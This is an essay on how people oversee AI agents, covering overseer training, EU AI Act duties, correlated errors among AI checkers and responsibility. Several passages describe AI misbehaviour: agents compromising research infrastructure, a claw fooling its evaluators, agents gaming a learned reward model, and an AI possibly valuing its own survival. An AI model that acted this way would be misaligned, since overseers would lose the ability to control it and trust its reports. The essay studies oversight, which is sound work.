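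Drills cost less for people who oversee software agents than for people who run a power station. A firm can copy its web shop, load the log of an old failure, and let a trainee take over from the agents a few steps before the damage happened. The trainee can then replay the failure and try a different response.

### A training sequence for three agents

A new overseer for the invoice, customer and web shop agents could go through these stages. The standards are illustrative, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

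| Stage | What the trainee does | Ready for the next stage when the trainee can |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | Pays bills, answers customers, restores the web shop from a copy | Match a month's payments to the bank statement alone |
| One agent | Writes the invoice agent's rules and approves every payment | Catch five out of five planted errors of each kind |
| Failure drills | Stops, corrects and restarts agents on copies of the firm's systems | Stop a wrong payment before the bank executes it |
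| Three agents | Supervises all of them, with more than one failing at a time | Help one agent while the others can do no harm |
| Regular practice | Does some work by hand each month and repeats the drills after a model change | Still meet the earlier standards |

Trainees work by hand first because they can't recognise a wrong payment without knowing what a right one looks like. The planted errors should include duplicates, fake suppliers and changed bank details, since practice with one kind may not help with another.

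Five planted errors are enough to screen out a careless trainee, but not to identify an excellent one. Someone who notices half of all duplicates has a 3% chance of catching five in a row, while someone who notices 80% has a 33% chance. By the rule of three, a trainee would have to catch 30 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%.

In the fourth stage, the trainer should also make changes that call for more or less checking. For example, the trainer could switch the reply agent to a new model and see whether the trainee starts reading every draft again. After 100 good drafts, the trainee should go back to reading only a sample, because someone who keeps checking every draft will soon have no time for the other two agents.

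In a small firm with no trainer, the manager could ask the accountant to alter two of last year's invoices and mix them with 18 unaltered ones. The manager then tries to find the altered ones. The exercise takes less than an hour and also shows which kinds of error the manager tends to miss.

### Where future overseers come from

Many people who oversee agents today learned the work by doing it. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a similar concern about factories, where former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems and later generations couldn't be expected to have their skills. A firm may not notice the problem for years because its current overseers still remember how to do the job.

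When the bookkeeping company employed 20 clerks, it trained future supervisors without planning to, because the clerks learned from paid work and the company could promote the best of them. Once agents do that work, the training becomes a separate cost. If a trainee has to process 3,000 invoices by hand at five minutes each, the company pays for 250 hours of work that an agent could have done. The trainee may then leave for a competitor that paid nothing for the training. Each company therefore has a reason to hire overseers trained elsewhere rather than train its own, but if every company does this, there will soon be no trained overseers to hire.

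The shortage could be smaller than this suggests. In Anthropic's data, people with intermediate knowledge did almost as well as experts, so overseers may not need a decade as a junior. AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and reported that learning with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. In the larger Norwegian trial, however, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but kept no significant gain when they later worked without it.

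Audits could provide some of the missing practice. A trainee could do the bookkeeping company's audits of one payment in 100, which take 50 hours a month. The company needs this work anyway, so training this way costs much less than having trainees process invoices by hand. But most payments would be correct, so the company would have to plant some errors and have an experienced person check the trainee's results.

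In another possible arrangement, which Tunguz calls a "rocket ship", junior staff keep their jobs and manage agents from the start. This maintains the supply of people but may not preserve knowledge, because juniors who have only ever supervised agents have never had the practice in doing the work themselves that older overseers have had and can lose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that build high-risk AI systems and for those that use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the builders' duties. A high-risk system must allow its overseers, as appropriate, to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias.

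The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The company must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Trainers could use real cases from these logs in their drills.

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, as described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, both duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants. They apply from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products such as machinery and medical devices.

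An agent that only pays a firm's invoices probably won't count as high-risk, so the manager in the example may never have these duties. But a more general AI literacy rule already applies to companies that provide or use AI systems. They must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though since July they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

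The two articles on oversight don't set a minimum number of training hours, a test for overseers or a limit on how many systems one person may supervise. A company could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning on a slide, but a warning alone did little for the students in the spacecraft experiment. A company that wants competent overseers should let them practise with failures and measure how many they catch.

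## Does the person at the top still oversee anything?

The person at the top of the pyramid sets rules, handles a few exceptions and audits a small sample, so nearly all the work happens out of their sight. Whether this still counts as oversight depends on five premises:

1. Agents do routine work reliably.
2. Someone can detect their failures.
3. Automatic checks can cover the levels between the agents and the person at the top.
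4. The attention people save goes to the decisions that matter.
5. The person at the top can still change the outcome.

In the bookkeeping company, one person is responsible for 30,000 payments a month and spends half their working time on them. If the premises hold, that person can find out when payments go wrong and stop the problem; otherwise, the person is signing for work that nobody controls.

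### Reliable agents and limited damage

Timothy B. Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, summer 2025) that agents can do routine tasks while people supervise them and make the strategic decisions. People have always delegated work to others who might make mistakes or pursue their own interests, and organisations have learned to manage that risk. Lee expects some organisations to supervise their agents badly, but he doesn't think delegation is a slippery slope to an AI takeover.

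Trusting agents with routine work is risky because an unusual case can look routine. The €4,800 reminder looked like any other bill, so the invoice agent handled it like one. By the rule of three, even a long clean record is weak evidence about rare, expensive mistakes. Passi and Singh add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

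Lee proposes limiting the damage an agent can do. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving each worker access only to what the job requires. The principle is hard to apply strictly to employees, because their tasks change during the week. But a firm can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, so the copy that reads bills needs no access to the bank account, and the copy that pays them can pay only known suppliers.

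These limits wouldn't have stopped the duplicate payment, which went to a known supplier, but they would stop a payment to a stranger. A reader objected under the article that a closed environment works only if the AI can't hack its way out, and the same is true of these limits. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Lee doesn't believe in superintelligence, and the case for control is much weaker for a reader who does.

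### Failures that look like success

Some failures can't be seen in the result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded.

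A firm can have the same problem if its invoice agent ignores invoice numbers and pays each supplier once a month. The agent will seem to work correctly until a supplier sends two bills in the same month.

Finding such a fault means reconstructing what the agent did, which can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

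Passi and Singh argue that oversight, as companies now design it, requires people to do what they can't. Builders offer pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work. The overseer can press the button but has no good way to tell when to press it. Passi and Singh still think human oversight will always be necessary. They want builders to make agents easier to inspect, and they want the organisations that use agents to give overseers the time, training and authority to act.

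A well-chosen check can make reading the full log unnecessary. In the same laboratory, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and anyone who knows flies can see at a glance if it doesn't. But the plot can still look right when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

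Detection therefore works best for failures whose signs someone already knows. To find other failures, an auditor has to redo some of the work from the original evidence, and a small sample is slow to reveal a rare fault. If the bookkeeping company's agent makes 30 wrong payments a month and the auditor checks one payment in 100, the auditor has a 26% chance of finding at least one that month. On average, the agent will have made 100 wrong payments by the time the auditor finds one.

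### Supervised delegation

In the 2022 book chapter *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo propose a type of AI, the delegate, that would suit the pyramid. It falls between a tool, which does only what its controls allow, and a fully autonomous AI, which pursues its own goals indefinitely. A delegate acts on request. It can interpret the request and make decisions along the way without asking, but it has no lasting goals outside the tasks people have given it.

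A delegate whose job is to pay this month's bills would work out how to pay them. It wouldn't renegotiate the firm's contracts, even if that would save money, and it wouldn't stop the manager from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept these losses because a clear boundary makes it harder to slide into full autonomy before people understand the risks.

There is a trade-off between safety and autonomy. An AI that doesn't wait for people can act faster than closely supervised competitors, as trading programs already do to a limited extent. But the more it does without people, the less chance they have to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

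Training alone can't guarantee that an AI delegate has no goals of its own. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an AI that trainers reward for following instructions in a virtual world full of traps. It learns to avoid the traps, since a trapped AI can't finish its task. It may value survival only as a means of finishing the task, or it may have come to value survival for its own sake, and its behaviour in training could be the same either way. They therefore want users to keep evaluating AIs after release, and to mark them down for harmful actions and also for useful ones that nobody requested.

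Human evaluation won't be enough in the long run, because AIs will act too fast and produce too much for people to follow. In chess and Go, experts already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves. An AI can also learn to fool its evaluators. In one experiment, people rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

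This is why Tallinn and Ngo think people must automate part of the supervision. One way is to train a model to imitate human ratings and use it to rate far more behaviour than people could. Another is to have AIs supervise other AIs, for instance by making two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Both methods still involve people. In one set of experiments, when people stopped supplying new ratings, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the rating model scored highly.

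### When AI checks AI

A second automatic check may add much less than its own accuracy suggests. Suppose the bookkeeping company runs two checks, and each misses 10% of wrong payments. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same payment is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

If the checks have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches nothing that got past the first, and together they still miss 10%. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical:

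share both miss = 0.10² + correlation × 0.10 × 0.90

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of AI judges correlate. Nine models from seven developers had to decide how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The table applies that figure to the company's 360 wrong payments a year:

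| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Wrong payments that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | About 4 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | About 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 36 |

The middle row is only an illustration, because judging sentences isn't the same as checking payments. But it shows that two checks can be useful and still let through four times as many mistakes as you would get from simple multiplication.

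Adding more judges helped very little. Kohli calculates that the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and that no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so an overseer who relies on unanimous verdicts will be wrong about one time in eleven. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

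Using another company's model for the second check doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models improved. AI judges in their tests gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers took accuracy into account.

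The problem also appears in a later test from October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

In the same test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This means that in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the correct answer. A company could catch most of these mistakes by sending every disagreement to a person instead of taking a vote. But with 15 models, the person might have to look at a great many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

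A better reply is to give the checker different evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss the value of such a check, because the check may help only in a small group of cases that someone can identify in advance. It cites a system that runs a logic program when five models split three to two. Comparing each bill with past bank payments is another such check, because it works even if every model mistakes the reminder for a bill.

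People can also supply different evidence, though they don't always. In Anthropic's test, the testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. Specialists may do better. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Yet no human had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and the best AI reviewer outscored the top-rated human on each paper. It therefore looks worthwhile to add one AI reviewer to a group of people, but not to replace the people with a panel of AI reviewers.

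### Where the saved attention goes

People who stop approving payments should have more time for the rules that agents follow, but public software projects suggest that they don't always use it that way. Many projects contain instruction files, which list the conventions coding agents should follow, the commands they should run and what they should leave alone. One wrong line in such a file can affect everything an agent does in that project.

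Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 proposed changes that touched such files. In about 72% of them, nobody substantively reviewed the instructions. Most of the edits were part of a larger change, where reviewers had other things to look at.

When three coding agents reviewed the instructions with access to the whole project, they found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns in the researchers' benchmark. People often objected that an instruction was incomplete, false, out of date or unnecessary. One project's file, for example, told agents to use a version of a programming language that didn't yet exist. AI reviewers concentrated more on structure. The test may understate how useful the agents were, because it gives no credit for real problems that only an AI noticed. But it suggests that the person at the top can't also hand the review of the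 rules over to AI.

Saved attention can also disappear because a firm stops paying for it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) warns that companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that do. AI systems could gain influence without scheming if people handed it to them. The paper treats this as avoidable and recommends that governments hold developers liable for foreseeable harm, make them show that their systems are safe, and be ready to restrict AI's autonomy in important roles.

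Lee calls the competition argument "a failure of imagination". Banks and hospitals could already work faster with less review, but they keep the review because a serious mistake does more harm than the delay. Many decisions also depend on physical work that limits how quickly they take effect. If an AI designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes 18 months, a month of human review adds only about 6% to the total time.

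Lee also describes approving Claude Code's commands without understanding many of them. The approval prompts were annoying, so Lee gave the agent blanket permission for the common commands. Lee made this decision without pressure from competitors and considered it reasonable because the agent could access only one folder of files.

Competition most threatens the checks that prevent rare disasters. Suppose one bookkeeping company approves every payment at a cost of €1, and a rival only audits, at 12.5 cents per payment. Once in 500,000 payments, the agent makes a mistake that costs €1 million and that approval would have prevented. The expected loss without approval is €2 per payment, so approval is worth its price. But at 30,000 payments a month, the rival will go almost 17 months on average before its first disaster. Until then it can charge 87.5 cents less per payment, and the careful company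 may lose all its customers.

If the rival's clients bear the loss, the rival has little reason to change even then. So Lee's reply works where mistakes show up quickly and the firm pays for them, as in much of aviation or banking. Bengio and colleagues have the stronger argument where harm is rare, appears late or falls on outsiders. Liability rules could change which of the two companies survives.

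### Changing the outcome from the top

Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that setting rules can be real oversight. Before the agent starts, the person states its purposes and limits, what it should weigh, and when it must ask. Afterwards the person inspects what it did and revises those instructions. Someone who oversees an agent this way still can't recover a payment that has already gone out.

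Their example is a research leader whose agent answers email and arranges meetings. Over a week, the agent declines a student's requests for supervision. Each refusal looks reasonable because the leader is busy, so a leader who approved messages one at a time might never notice the problem. Only the refusals taken together show that the student no longer has a supervisor. They also remind the leader that students should come first, a rule that had seemed too obvious to write down.

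The new rule helps the following month, but the student has still missed the meetings. Control from the top therefore mainly affects future outcomes. To change the current one, the firm also needs delays, reversible steps or an alert that reaches someone in time, and that person must still have the skill to act on it. Baum and colleagues accept that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if people can't inspect its work and revise its instructions.

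Lee argues that human revision can still be useful when an AI is very capable, because good decisions depend on context and values as well as intelligence. A chief executive who sees the plan for a factory may realise that the original request left out an important goal, or may know something from a private conversation with a customer. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of aims, but it doesn't help them find a technical fault that they can't understand.

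### Responsibility without real control

Suppose a company asks a clerk to approve 200 payments an hour, and one of them goes to a criminal. The clerk had 18 seconds to look at it. The record shows a human approval, and the company may be tempted to stop its investigation there.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made things worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in a vital tank, so they had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble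 with the filters where the accident began.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts the same with AI. If a medical chatbot recommends drugs that a patient shouldn't take, people may blame the nurse whose job was to catch its errors.

Overseers seem to feel less responsible when they have no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone and chose what to do in ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. After a crash, people with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The clerk with an approve button and a reject button could therefore feel responsible without having the information needed to choose. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

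*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an agent that manages loans, including some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. It argues that the company remains accountable under EU data protection law, and that human review is a safety measure that doesn't transfer the company's duty to the reviewer. The book presents this as its own view, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its work.

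*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, on those who configure agents. Firms could no longer use an agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse, which would give them a strong reason to keep useful checks. In a small firm, though, the person who configures the agent may be a manager who cannot examine the model. The rule could turn that manager into another crumple zone unless the builder also carries part of the liability.

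Baum and colleagues distinguish having to answer for a failure from deserving blame for it. The person in charge must be able to explain the rules they set and how they inspected the results, even if they couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake.

This fits the cases in the bookkeeping company fairly well. Duplicate bills are a familiar problem, so whoever wrote the agent's rules should have to explain why none of them covered duplicates. If the payment screen hid the information that would have exposed the criminal, whoever built it should have to explain why. The clerk should have to answer for ignoring a clear warning, but the company should too, for allowing only 18 seconds.

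### Which premises carry the argument

The pyramid can still work when agents are unreliable. If an agent pays one bill in ten wrongly, but the company notices each mistake the same day and gets the money back, oversight is working even though the agent is annoying. The pyramid can also work with poor automatic checks if more people stay in the middle levels, which makes it wider and more expensive.

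Oversight from the top doesn't work if nobody detects the agents' failures. Greater reliability makes failures rarer but also makes people less likely to look for them, and extra checks that miss the same failures add false confidence. Detecting a failure is of little use if nobody can act on it. An auditor who discovers in March that an agent emailed customers' addresses to strangers in January can write a better rule but can't take back the emails.

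The argument therefore rests mainly on being able to detect failures and change the outcome. Both depend more on the task than on the agent. For example, a firm can meet both conditions with very little human time if it holds payments to known suppliers until the evening and compares them with its bank records. But if it lets an agent choose its research strategy, it may not learn for months that the choice was wrong, however good the model is.

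Where both conditions hold, a person can control the agents, but whether anyone uses that control depends on whether someone is still watching. Better models can't guarantee that, because the firm, its customers and the law determine whether someone is still paid to watch.
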